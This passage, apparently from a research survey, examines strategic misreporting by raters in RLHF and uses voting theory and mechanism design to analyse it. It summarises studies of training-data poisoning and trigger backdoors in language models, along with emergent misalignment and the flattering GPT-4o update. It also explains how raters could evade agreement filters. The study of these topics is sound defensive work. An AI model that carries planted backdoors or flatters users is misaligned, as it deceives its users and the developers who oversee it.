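The training method also matters. Hillel and colleagues repeated the experiment with direct preference optimization, which fits the language model to comparisons, and reported an effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. These effects are much smaller than the KTO results, though they call them comparable.

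Training barely changed the model's general ability. On a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, the model scored 63.2% before training and 62.9% after training with privileged access, and its score stayed at around 60% in the experiments with an ordinary user. A developer who checked only for lost ability would have missed the attack. But the test doesn't show that the effect stayed within one topic, because a change in tone or values might not affect answers to exam questions.

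### The number of false reports and their share

Hillel and colleagues also varied the number of false and ordinary examples. Before training, the model picked fake financial news over the truth in 34% of multiple-choice questions, which suggests that it was often guessing. The saboteur could still raise the rate to 73% with 100 false examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. Success depended mainly on the number of false examples and much less on their share. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary feedback was "largely orthogonal" to the false examples. In the formula above, this would mean that its sum with the false examples was close to zero, so it did little to counteract them.

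Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) had found the same pattern at an earlier stage of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on ordinary text, mixed with documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. When they fine-tuned finished models, the number of false examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data, which they varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

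This fits the earlier formula by Hardt and colleagues, which implies that ordinary data dilutes a group's reports only if it concerns the same subject. On a popular subject, though, the number of ordinary ratings grows with the whole collection, so a misreporter needs a certain share of the ratings on that subject.

Some evidence from RLHF shows that the share of false data can matter. Rando and Tramèr tried to plant a trigger that would make a model comply with any harmful request, and failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was false. They were attempting a far broader change than planting a false claim about one animal. The behaviours that Souly and colleagues planted were also fairly simple and depended on a trigger. Further training on clean data gradually weakened one of them, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether any would survive the later training that turns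 a raw model into an assistant.

The share also matters when the data harms the model in general, without teaching any particular behaviour. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a random part of the training text of small language models and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The loss grew approximately as

$$C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

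where ε is the corrupted share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it trains. Careless raters resemble this case more than strategic raters do, because their errors do not all push in one direction.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

So far the false reports have affected only the subject they were about, or one close to it. But some training on narrow subjects changes a model's behaviour much more widely. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It can occur in fairly large models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that after a 70-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on risky financial data, its rate of misaligned answers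 rose from 0% to 40.7% and its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The apparent intent behind training examples strongly affects how broadly a model generalizes from them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues also trained models on nearly the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. A model can generalize from the sort of character who would write an answer as well as from the answer itself.

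A harmless narrow lesson can spread too. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to name birds using obsolete American names from an 1838 book. It began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three explanations: fine-tuning may strengthen a misaligned persona already present in the model, the model may respond to the intent or context that the data implies, or the effect may come from the training process itself. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers evidence for the first. It found a pattern in the model's internal activity that four unrelated kinds of bad data had in common. Suppressing the pattern during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised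 the rate to as much as 45.4%. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions whether the broad effect is surprising from the original model's perspective, and cites research arguing that broad misalignment is easier to produce than misalignment on a single task.

These results matter for raters because the simplest change that fits a set of ratings may be a general one. Suppose some raters want a chatbot to be a little firmer about immigration and exaggerate by always choosing the harshest answer. Training might make the model harsher only about immigration, or about everything. The experiments on emergent misalignment used written examples, usually all bad, rather than ratings of which a minority were exaggerated. They show that narrow training can have broad effects, but not how often false ratings would cause them.

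In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains increased broad misalignment. If ratings work the same way, a rater who exaggerates a little on every subject could change the model's general character more than one who makes all their false reports on a single topic.

### Saboteurs and ordinary raters

Hillel and colleagues used small models and simulated someone who wanted to plant falsehoods. They acknowledge that commercial models are much larger and that the developers may have safeguards outsiders can't test. But size alone may not protect a model. Souly and colleagues needed no more false documents for larger models than for smaller ones, and they cite a study by Bowen and colleagues that found larger models more vulnerable to false data.

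A rater's motive has limited effect on how far a report spreads, because the training method receives the same thumbs-up whatever the reason for it, but it strongly affects which reports developers receive. A saboteur's examples all support one claim about an imaginary animal, and no other ratings contradict them because nobody else has an opinion about it. Strategic raters tend to care about subjects that many others also rate, such as politics or how cautious a chatbot should be. Some will exaggerate in one direction and some in the other, so their lies will partly cancel. The experiments therefore show what a consistent, unopposed set of false reports can do, which is probably close to the worst case for ordinary disagreements.

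### Whether honest ratings cancel a false one

Honest ratings on the same topic should work against a false report, as similar data sometimes does. In one experiment by Schrodi and colleagues, a model trained on another model's output picked up that model's preference, but the effect nearly vanished when 25% of the data came from a model without the preference.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can also increase the spread. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 600 examples with the old bird names, in which every request began with the user name Michael. The model then answered Michael's questions on other subjects in a 19th-century style only 8.1% of the time. They next added up to 20,000 examples in which users with other names asked for a bird and got a current name. With all 20,000, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael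 and stayed low for everyone else.

With only the first 600 examples, the model cannot tell whether the old names go with birds or with Michael. The additional examples show that birds alone don't call for old names, so the model attributes them to Michael. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple statistical model, in which the share of the planted trait that appears when the trigger is present is

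$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of planted examples, $n_c$ is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the clean examples are to the planted ones. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task (naming birds) and to the trigger (the name Michael). With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 planted examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, with q = 1, raises L to 76%. Adding 100,000 unrelated examples, with q = 0, leaves L at 3%.

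None of the clean examples used by Clarke and colleagues contain the name Michael, so they never contradict the planted ones. Suppose that strategic raters favour one side of a land dispute in their town, and honest raters judge similar answers about disputes elsewhere. The honest ratings might teach the model that this town is an exception, which would keep the effect of the false reports from spreading to other towns but could strengthen it in this one. Honest ratings about the same town would be more likely to cancel the false ones, because the two would directly conflict. This is an extrapolation, since the study used two small models and written examples, not ratings.

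The same research shows that checking one person's ratings in isolation may reveal little. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on simple tasks, together with an instruction that asked for the cheating. When that instruction later appeared in the prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, close to the 4.3% for the untrained model. When four-fifths of the training set consisted of clean examples without the instruction, the figure was 15.7%. A developer who tested a suspicious batch of feedback by training on it alone could conclude that it was harmless, then mix it with clean data and produce a more misaligned model.

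### Reports that backfire

A misreporter cannot choose where a false report spreads. In the example with warnings, suppose the shared weight also controls warnings in recipes, a subject nobody rated. If the tenth rater gains 1 from the lie on medicines but loses 2 because the recipe warnings annoy them, they would have been better off telling the truth.

Developers can partly predict where narrow training will have effects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that emergent misalignment affects some questions much more than others. They could predict which ones from the model's internal activity as it read each question before the narrow training. Raters can't see that activity. Zhang and colleagues also looked for a training schedule that would teach the narrow lesson just as well with less broad misalignment, but found no strong example. Since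 people with full control over training struggle to contain a lesson, a rater who can only give feedback has little chance of doing so.

A false report also spreads to other questions just as a sincere one would. If a rater who wants slightly shorter answers always picks the shortest, the model may become terse where the rater wanted detail, and the developer has no way to know that the rater was exaggerating. This risk may discourage raters who think about it, but the others will lie anyway and may end up with a model that suits neither them nor anyone else.

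## Whether repeated feedback helps misreporters or corrects them

A voter casts one ballot and officials count it once, but a rater may judge answers for months while the developer releases successive versions of a model. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after launching it in ChatGPT. After each version, misreporters can learn what works and try again, while developers and other raters can notice the misreporting and counter it. Even in Kavner and Xia's elections, where voters take turns revising their ballots, they eventually stop and accept a winner, whereas model training has no such end point.

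### Learning from the last version

Suppose four raters score an answer and the developer averages the scores. Three report 5 and the fourth honestly reports 4, so the average is 4.75. With only one round, the fourth rater would have to guess the other reports to know how far to exaggerate. If the developer publishes the average and asks again, the rater can calculate that the other three reports add up to 4 × 4.75 − 4 = 15, so a report of 1 would give the average they want, (1 + 15) / 4 = 4.

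This works only if the others repeat their reports and the rater can see the effect of their own report. Chatbot users can't see that effect, because one rating among a million hardly moves an average, and OpenAI says an update often combines many small training changes that it has tested separately. A user who notices shorter answers in the new version can't tell whether ratings caused the change. An organized group has a better chance because its ratings might have a visible effect, but it would still have to separate that effect from those of everything else the developer changed.

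Some people may keep misreporting even if they see no sign that it works, much as participants in Treiman and colleagues' study kept rejecting unfair offers after the training had stopped.

### Ratings that shape the next answers

Following Dai and Fleisig, An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that in RLHF the model changes as the developer collects data. In later rounds, raters see answers from a model that earlier ratings have already changed.

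How much this matters depends on whether the penalty for drift applies to drift from the previous version of the model or from the original. In an earlier example, exaggeration raised answer A's share of the choices against answer B from 50% to 52%, and at β = 10 the trained model gave A 69% of the time. Suppose the developer repeats the process and raters keep choosing A 52% of the time. If the penalty applies to drift from the previous version, each round multiplies the odds of A by the same factor. If it always applies to drift from the original model, as in the method that Hao and Duan (2024) propose in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, A stays at 69%.

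| Rounds of training | How often the model gives A, if the penalty is for drift from the previous version | How often the model gives A, if the penalty is for drift from the original model | Share of pairs that set A against B, if the penalty is for drift from the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 69% | 43% |
| 2 | 83% | 69% | 28% |
| 3 | 92% | 69% | 15% |

The last column assumes that the developer draws both answers in a pair from the current model. As B becomes rare, raters get fewer chances to vote for it, so honest raters need more time to reverse the change. A developer could avoid this by writing some B answers, but would first have to know that B was missing.

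### When later ratings pull the model back

The table assumes that raters' choices never change. But people often judge an answer by how close it comes to what they want, so once a model has moved too far in one direction, they start to prefer answers in the other direction.

Suppose a model writes 300-word answers and five raters want answers of 100, 150, 200, 300 and 400 words. In each round the developer shows them one answer slightly shorter than the current length and one slightly longer, then moves the model a small step toward the majority's choice. Three of the five pick the shorter answer until the length reaches 200 words, the median, where two raters want less and two want more. No one can gain by lying along the way. The rater who wants 400 words already picks the longer answer every time, so lying can't give that rater any more influence. If the developer had instead asked each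 rater for an ideal length and averaged the numbers, honest reports would have given 230 words, and that rater could have got exactly 400 by answering 1,250 while the others answered honestly.

Real training is less orderly than the example. Two answers usually differ in many ways at once, training at a high β takes large steps, and raters who waver between similar answers can still exaggerate by choosing the same way every time. But the example suggests that developers give raters less reason to exaggerate if they collect fresh comparisons on every version than if they ask for scores and average them.

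### Judging raters by their record

Repeated feedback also gives the developer a history for each rater. Cai and Li's filter, which keeps users who tend to favour the stronger of two models, depends on these histories, but they can be ambiguous. A user who picks the stronger model's answer 60% of the time may be fully attentive, if that answer is better 60% of the time, or may have an attentiveness of only 0.2, if that answer is always better. Cai and Li therefore suggest that engineers or language experts first label a few dozen examples to find out how far apart the models are. Even then, it takes about 100 choices to distinguish with any confidence between a 60% user and one who chooses at random, and many users will never make that many.

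Hao and Duan go further and adjust each rater's influence after every round, which might last a week. The current model writes pairs of answers to a set of prompts, and every rater sees the same pairs. For each pair, a rater reports a number from 0 to 1, the probability that the first answer is the better one. The developer combines the reports in a weighted average and trains the next version on the result. After releasing that version, the developer learns from customers' experience which answer in each pair they actually preferred, and records 1 for the first answer or 0 for the second. All raters start with a weight of 1, and after each round the developer updates it:

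$$w_{t+1} = w_t\left(1 - \alpha \times \text{average of } (\text{report} - \text{outcome})^2\right)$$

where α sets how harshly the method punishes errors. Every weight falls over time, but only the weights relative to one another affect the average.

Squaring the error is what makes honesty pay. Take a rater who believes that customers will prefer the first answer with a probability of 70%. If the rater reports 0.7, the expected squared error is

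$$0.7 \times (1 - 0.7)^2 + 0.3 \times (0.7 - 0)^2 = 0.21$$

A rater who thinks an outcome has a 0.7 chance, and is penalized by squared error, expects the smallest penalty, 0.21, from reporting 0.7. Reporting 0.5 raises the expected penalty to 0.25, and exaggerating to 1 raises it to 0.30. Meteorologists grade rain forecasts the same way, and Hao and Duan compare strategic raters to forecasters who overstate the chance of rain to gain influence.

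Because the penalties multiply, raters who keep exaggerating lose much of their weight. One of Hao and Duan's simulations uses 5 raters and 100 rounds, for which their formula sets α at about 0.12. A rater who always reports 1 when they believe 0.7 would end up with about a third of the weight of an honest rater with the same beliefs.

Hao and Duan prove that honest reporting maximizes a rater's expected weight over all rounds. They also compare the developer's total squared error with that of the most accurate single rater, whom the developer could identify only in hindsight. With N raters and T rounds, the developer's extra error is at most

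$$3\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

This bound, divided by the number of rounds, shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows. Under a plain average, the extra error per round may never shrink, because the best rater never gains influence over the others.

The bound shrinks slowly, though. With 5 raters, it is still 0.27 per round after 100 rounds, which is almost two years of weekly rounds. A developer who ignored all the raters and always entered 0.5 would have an error of only 0.25, so the guarantee is useless at that point. The bound would take 10,000 rounds to fall to 0.027. The method may do much better in practice than in the worst case. In Hao and Duan's simulations, the weights came to match the raters' accuracy, and the extra error per round fell toward zero. But those simulations used randomly generated preferences rather than real people's.

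### What the weights reward

The proof that raters do best by reporting honestly assumes that they want as much weight as possible. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real raters care about how the finished model behaves. Such a rater can give up some weight to influence that behavior. Suppose each round has 50 pairs, and a rater reports honestly on 49 of them but reports 0 instead of 0.7 on the one pair about the subject they care about. After 100 rounds, they would still have 89% of the weight of an honest rater. With five raters, each lie would lower the average on that subject by 13 or 14 percentage points. Lying in the final round carries no penalty, because there is no later round in which the rater could lose influence.

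Hao and Duan find that the median does not produce honest reports in their setting, which seems to contradict the earlier sections. This result also depends on the assumption about motives. Their raters want the developer to use their own report, not just a result close to their view. If all the others report 0.4, a report of 0.6 cannot be the median, so raters can settle on any common number, whatever they believe.

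The method also needs a fact to check reports against, and it uses what customers preferred. Hao and Duan treat a rater's own preference and their forecast of the customers' preference as the same thing. When the two differ, raters gain more weight by reporting the forecast. A rater who likes blunt answers but expects 80% of customers to choose polite ones gets the most weight by reporting 0.8 for politeness. On contested questions, people in the minority would have to misreport their preferences to keep their influence, and the developer would learn from them only an early estimate of what the majority wants.

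### A limited supply of strong claims

Economists have found a way to discourage exaggeration without checking reports against the truth. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) begins with two people who must choose between two options. Each person prefers one option either strongly, so that getting it is worth 2 to them, or weakly, so that it is worth 1. All four combinations of option and strength are equally likely. The ideal rule would choose the option with the greater total benefit and toss a coin in a tie. But if the two people are asked how strongly they feel, both will always say "strongly". For a single decision, the best rule that gives them no reason to lie is an ordinary vote, with a coin toss when they disagree.

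Now suppose the same two people face many such decisions, and each must claim a strong preference on exactly half of them. When the other person reports honestly, a strong claim raises one's chance of getting the preferred option from 62.5% to 87.5%. That increase is worth 0.5 on a question where the preference is strong and 0.25 where it is weak, so a person who moves a strong claim from the first kind of question to the second loses 0.5 and gains 0.25. This requirement makes honesty the better choice, and when the two disagree, their average combined benefit rises from 1.5 under the coin toss to 1.75.

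Jackson and Sonnenschein prove a general version of this, without payments, for any number of people and any efficient rule, meaning no other rule could raise one person's expected benefit without lowering someone else's. Each person must report every type of preference about as often as it occurs in the population. As the number of linked decisions grows, each person's average benefit approaches what it would be under the rule if everyone were honest, and the maximum gain for any colluding group shrinks toward zero.

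The ration does force some lies. For example, a person who feels strongly about 60 questions out of 100 but has only 50 strong claims must understate at least 10 of their views. The share of forced lies is at most roughly proportional to 1/√K for K decisions, so quadrupling the number of decisions halves this upper limit. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) showed in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"* that people may also lie somewhat more than the ration requires. They corrected a bound in the original paper and confirmed that the share of lies still approaches zero as the number of decisions grows.

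Ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are not rationed. A user who clicks thumbs-down on an answer they found acceptable can do the same on the next one without losing influence elsewhere. In the two-person example, if strong claims were unlimited, a person would gain 0.25 from each false one with no offsetting loss. Both people would then make strong claims every time, so the claims would no longer carry any information about strength.

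A developer could ration emphasis, for instance by letting each rater mark ten judgments a month as especially important. This might work for paid raters, who judge many answers under one identity, but users could get around it by opening more accounts. Several of Jackson and Sonnenschein's other assumptions fit chatbots badly. The designer must know how often people really feel strongly, but users differ, and someone with strong views on almost everything would have to understate most of them. When decisions come one after another, people must care almost as much about later ones as about the present one, and a user who expects to switch chatbots next month does not. The decisions must also be separate, so that each strong claim affects only one of them. If a model generalizes, a strong claim about immigration may also affect answers about crime, and a rater who wants to influence both could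 do so with one mark.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update is the best-documented case of user feedback making a deployed chatbot worse and the developer reversing the change. The feedback was apparently sincere, so this was not misreporting.

The update included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, fresher data, and changes to memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI had judged each change beneficial on its own. It considered the clicks often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Its early assessment was that each change may have contributed to the flattery once they were combined.

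Several layers of testing did not stop the release. The model generally did well on fixed sets of questions. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users, and no test before release measured flattery, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers were more worried about the change in the model's tone and style than about flattery. The trial with a small number of users relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal the company had just added to training. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up clicks will probably get them in a trial too. Such a trial would be no better at catching a bias from strategic ratings.

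OpenAI corrected its mistake within days, whereas a town that elects the wrong mayor usually has to wait years. The company started releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored early use and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

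The speed depended on conditions that strategic misreporting might not meet. The change was abrupt, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and the company still had a version without the fault. Suppose instead that a group of raters had pushed the model slightly in one political direction with each of five updates. No single update would have stood out, and restoring the previous version would have undone only the last of the five. OpenAI's rollback also had a drawback, because it removed the update's other changes along with the flattery.

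The case also shows a weakness in using customers' reactions to judge raters. Users in the trial liked the flattering model. If OpenAI had weighted its raters by Hao and Duan's method, treating those reactions as the truth, raters who chose flattering answers would have gained influence and those who objected would have lost it.

OpenAI concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Depending on how a company measures long-term satisfaction, it could also be harder to manipulate than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A user can click a thumb in a second, but to fake months of dissatisfaction they might have to use the chatbot less or keep using it while pretending to dislike it.

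The company also planned to let some users volunteer to test new versions before release. Volunteers might have caught the flattery, but they would be a small, self-selected group who knew their opinions could delay a launch. A volunteer with an agenda would have far more influence than one user among 500 million, and would find out much sooner what the next version was like.

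## Whether hiding the aggregation rule deters misreporting

Unlike voters, raters don't know how a developer filters and weights their reports, or how closely the finished model follows the scores. An and Du write that annotators become strategic agents "once they understand the aggregation rule". If so, developers might keep raters honest by hiding the rule. Voting theorists have studied the same idea in elections, where it works only under some conditions.

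### A voter who doesn't know the voting method

Holliday and Pacuit studied a voter who knows every other ballot and knows that officials will use one of several voting methods, but not which one. Their example is a hiring committee whose members announce their rankings in turn. The last member has heard all the other rankings, but the chair may not have said how the committee will combine them.

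One of their elections shows how this uncertainty can discourage a lie. Five people rank three options:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | C, B, A |
| 2 | A, C, B |
| 1 | B, A, C |

One of the two voters who rank the options C, B, A considers submitting B, A, C instead. The officials might use the Borda count, the Hare method or the Baldwin method. The Hare method repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices until one option has a majority. The Baldwin method repeatedly removes the option with the lowest Borda score.

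| Method | Winner if the voter is honest | Winner if the voter lies | Effect on the voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hare | A | B | Better: second choice instead of last |
| Baldwin | A | B | Better: second choice instead of last |
| Borda | C | A | Worse: last choice instead of first |

Holliday and Pacuit define three kinds of manipulation, which suit voters with different attitudes to risk. A lie is a sure manipulation if it gives the voter a better result under every method that officials might use. It is a safe manipulation if it never gives a worse result and gives a better one under at least one method. It is an expected manipulation if it is more likely to give a better result than a worse one. The lie above is a sure manipulation if the voter has ruled out the Borda count. If all three methods are equally likely, it is only an expected manipulation, because it gives a better result under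 two methods and a worse one under the Borda count.

Expected manipulation does not account for how much the voter gains or loses. If the voter gets a benefit of 2 from C, 1 from B and 0 from A, honesty and lying both give an average benefit of 2/3, so this voter has no reason to lie.

### How much uncertainty helps

Holliday and Pacuit wrote a program that went through every combination of rankings in small elections under 11 voting methods. For each set of methods, it calculated the share of combinations in which at least one voter had a sure manipulation. When a method produced a tie, their main measure counted a new result as better only if none of the new winners was worse for the voter than any of the old ones and at least one was better.

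| Election with three options | Methods the voter thinks possible | Share of combinations with a sure manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 voters | Borda only | 25% |
| 4 voters | Strict Nanson only | 15% |
| 4 voters | Borda or Strict Nanson | 0% |
| 7 voters | Plurality only | 29% |
| 7 voters | Hare only | 9% |
| 7 voters | Plurality or Hare | 9% |

Strict Nanson repeatedly removes every option with a below-average Borda score. Holliday and Pacuit proved that pairing it with the Borda count eliminates sure manipulation in every election with three options and at least four voters. Pairing Plurality with Hare helps only officials who want to use Plurality, since Hare alone is already at 9%.

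The 0% is reassuring only if voters stay honest unless a lie is certain to succeed. The proof shows that whenever a lie improves the Borda result for a voter, it leaves the Strict Nanson result unchanged, so the lie can't backfire. A voter who lies whenever it can do them no harm therefore still has every opportunity that the Borda count offers.

Uncertainty about the voting method also deters manipulation less as the number of options grows. With four options and three voters, no two of Borda, Baldwin and Coombs (which removes the option with the most last places) eliminated sure manipulation, though the three together did. With four options and four voters, adding methods can fail to eliminate it. Suppose one voter ranks the options A, B, C, D, another ranks them B, D, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B, D. Ten of the 11 methods elect C. If the first voter submits B, D, C, A instead, all ten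 produce a tie between B and C, which the first voter prefers. Holliday and Pacuit proved that this can also happen with more options and more voters.

Uncertainty can even create opportunities for safe manipulation, because the lie has to help under only one method. With three options and seven voters, a voter who is unsure whether officials will use Borda or Hare has a safe manipulation in more cases than one who knows the method is Borda or one who knows it is Hare. Uncertainty between some pairs, such as Coombs and Hare with six voters, allows safe manipulation in fewer cases than either method alone, but no pair did so with seven voters.

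*Manipulation Under Voting Rule Uncertainty* (Elkind and Erdélyi, 2012) studies how hard it is for a manipulator with a list of possible rules to find a ballot that makes their favourite candidate win under all of them. For a single voter and most of the usual rules that are easy to manipulate individually, the list hardly makes the problem harder. The voter puts the favourite first, then fills the other places one at a time with any candidate who would still score below the favourite under every rule on the list. If no such candidate remains for a place, no ballot will work.

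Groups face a harder problem than individuals. Elkind and Erdélyi proved that coordinating two ballots to win under both Plurality and Borda is computationally hard, although doing so for every scoring rule at once is easy. These results cover how hard it is to find a successful lie, but not how often one exists.

### Average or median

In the earlier example with true ratings of 3, 6 and 6, the first rater's false 0 lowered the average from 5 to 4 but left the median at 6. If that rater doesn't know whether the developer uses the average or the median, the lie either helps or changes nothing, so it is a safe manipulation and secrecy does not deter it. If the rater thinks the two rules are equally likely, lying brings the expected result half a point closer to 3.

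In the five-person election, the lie helped under one method and hurt under another. Common ways to combine ratings rarely differ like this. With an average, a median, an average with unknown weights, or an average that leaves out the highest and lowest ratings, lowering one rating either lowers the combined score or leaves it unchanged. A rater who expects the score to be too high therefore knows which way to exaggerate without knowing the rule, but still needs some idea of what the others will report.

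Standard RLHF follows the same pattern in the idealized setting of Wojtowicz and colleagues, where the raters' joint influence on the model's behaviour is a weighted average of the influence each rater's reports would have had alone. A rater who doesn't know the weights can still tell which way a report will push the model.

Hiding the rule also fails to deter the earlier lie, in which the third of three raters picked C and D over A. If the developer fits a reward model to all the comparisons, the lie gives B the top score. If the developer first reduces each comparison to the majority's choice, A still wins all its comparisons by two votes to one, and the lie has no effect. The rater is therefore no worse off for lying, whichever of these two rules the developer uses.

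People also act on guesses about rules they can't see. Nearly half of the survey answers that Cen and colleagues collected described strategic behaviour on music and video services, whose users almost certainly didn't know exactly how the algorithms weighed a click. An and Du may therefore be too optimistic in suggesting that raters become strategic only once they understand the rule, because raters need only a rough idea of it.

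### When exaggeration can backfire

Exaggerating becomes risky if an extreme report might not count. Suppose the developer discards any rating more than a certain distance from the median and averages the rest. With a cut-off of 4 points, the first rater's honest rating of 3 counts and the average is 5. A report of 0 is 6 points from the median, so the developer discards it and the average becomes 6, which is further from what the rater wants.

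If the rater knows the cut-off, they can exaggerate up to it. With a cut-off of 4, a report of 2 stays in and lowers the average to 4.67. If they know only that the cut-off is 3, 4, 5 or 6, each equally likely, they have to weigh the chance of moving the score against the chance of being ignored:

| First rater's report | Cut-off 3 | Cut-off 4 | Cut-off 5 | Cut-off 6 | Average distance from the desired 3 |
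|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (honest) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.17 |
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.50 |

The figures show how far the final score is from 3. The rater gains nothing on average by exaggerating slightly and does worse by exaggerating more. If the developer had announced any cut-off from 4 to 6, the rater would have benefited from lying. Hiding a cut-off can therefore deter exaggeration, even though hiding the choice between an average and a median does not.

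But a strict cut-off encourages a different lie. If the cut-off is 2, the developer discards the honest 3 and the average is 6. The rater does better by reporting 4, which stays in and lowers the average to 5.33. Raters with unusual views then have a reason to move toward the majority, and the developer sees more agreement than there is.

Whether raters should fear such a filter depends on the company. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares the published methods of several developers. For InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI used agreement with its researchers to choose raters, with a flexible minimum of 75%. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022 that they did not filter workers by agreement, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. An unusual opinion could therefore have excluded a rater at OpenAI but not, by itself, at Anthropic.

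Cai and Li's filter leaves room for selective lying, and so does one like OpenAI's. Even if the company kept checking its raters after hiring them and held them to the same 75% minimum, a rater whose honest answers match the researchers' 90% of the time could falsify 15% of their comparisons and still pass. That would be enough to lie in every comparison on one or two political subjects.

### Whether the rule can stay secret

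Even if ignorance of the rule discourages some lies, Conitzer and colleagues object that "we often cannot guarantee such ignorance", just as computer engineers often can't guarantee security through obscurity, which means protecting a system by hiding how it works. The protection disappears once someone learns how the system works, and the owner may not notice.

A developer's rule can become known in many ways. OpenAI published its 75% minimum in a research paper. Employees can take knowledge of the rule to new jobs, and paid raters can compare their instructions and notice who stops getting work. A single chatbot user would struggle to infer much about the rule from the model's behaviour, but an organized group might be able to over several versions.

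Voters can sometimes infer a hidden rule from the fact that it is hidden. Holliday and Pacuit note that in some elections, leaving voters unsure whether the method is Borda or Hare reduces safe manipulation compared with openly using Borda, but not compared with openly using Hare. An official who wanted Hare would have no reason to hide it, so a voter who knows this can infer that the method is Borda. Holliday and Pacuit think officials who expect such voters should create uncertainty between two methods only when it leaves fewer opportunities for safe manipulation than announcing either one.

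Hiding the rule also gives an advantage to insiders who know it, because they can still exaggerate without being filtered out. If the cut-off in the example above is 6, an insider can report 0 and bring the average down to 4. An outsider who has the same opinion but fears the filter reports 3, which leaves the average at 5. If the rule were published, both could exaggerate equally, and raters who disagree with them could respond.

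A median rule avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on secrecy. Kleine Buening and colleagues can publish every detail of their method without making it easier to manipulate, although the method needs conditions that real training may not meet. But secrecy is hard to replace in some routine checks. A paid rater who recognized the test questions with known answers could answer them carefully and everything else carelessly or dishonestly.

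### What developers have disclosed

The aggregation rule is already mostly secret. As described earlier, the training summaries that the EU requires from OpenAI and Anthropic do not state how much weight human preferences carry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the 2025 edition also changed the indicators and added companies. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) calls the whole industry "systemically opaque" about it.

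A company might get full marks on the index without revealing its aggregation rule, because none of the 100 indicators specifically concerns how a company combines conflicting judgments. The indicators cover whether a company uses customers' data in training and tells them so, what instructions it gives the people who produce data, and how it processes the data it collects. Disclosing how it processes data could reveal a filter.

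The most detailed accounts are research papers about older models, such as those from 2022 that Coyne compares, and companies may have changed their methods since. Coyne finds that developers often give only partial reasons for their choices, or none. None of these sources shows a company hiding its rule to discourage misreporting. Commercial secrecy and a lack of outside pressure are simpler explanations for the missing information.

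### The cost to honest raters and outsiders

Secrecy also affects honest raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles they might play: applying the developer's own standards to new cases, providing evidence about facts or public opinion, or deciding on the public's behalf how the model should behave. The same answer could deserve a different rating in each role. OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which in Coyne's view left it unclear whether to apply company policy, their own judgment or the community's standards. If raters unknowingly answer different questions, the developer combines reports that don't measure the same thing.

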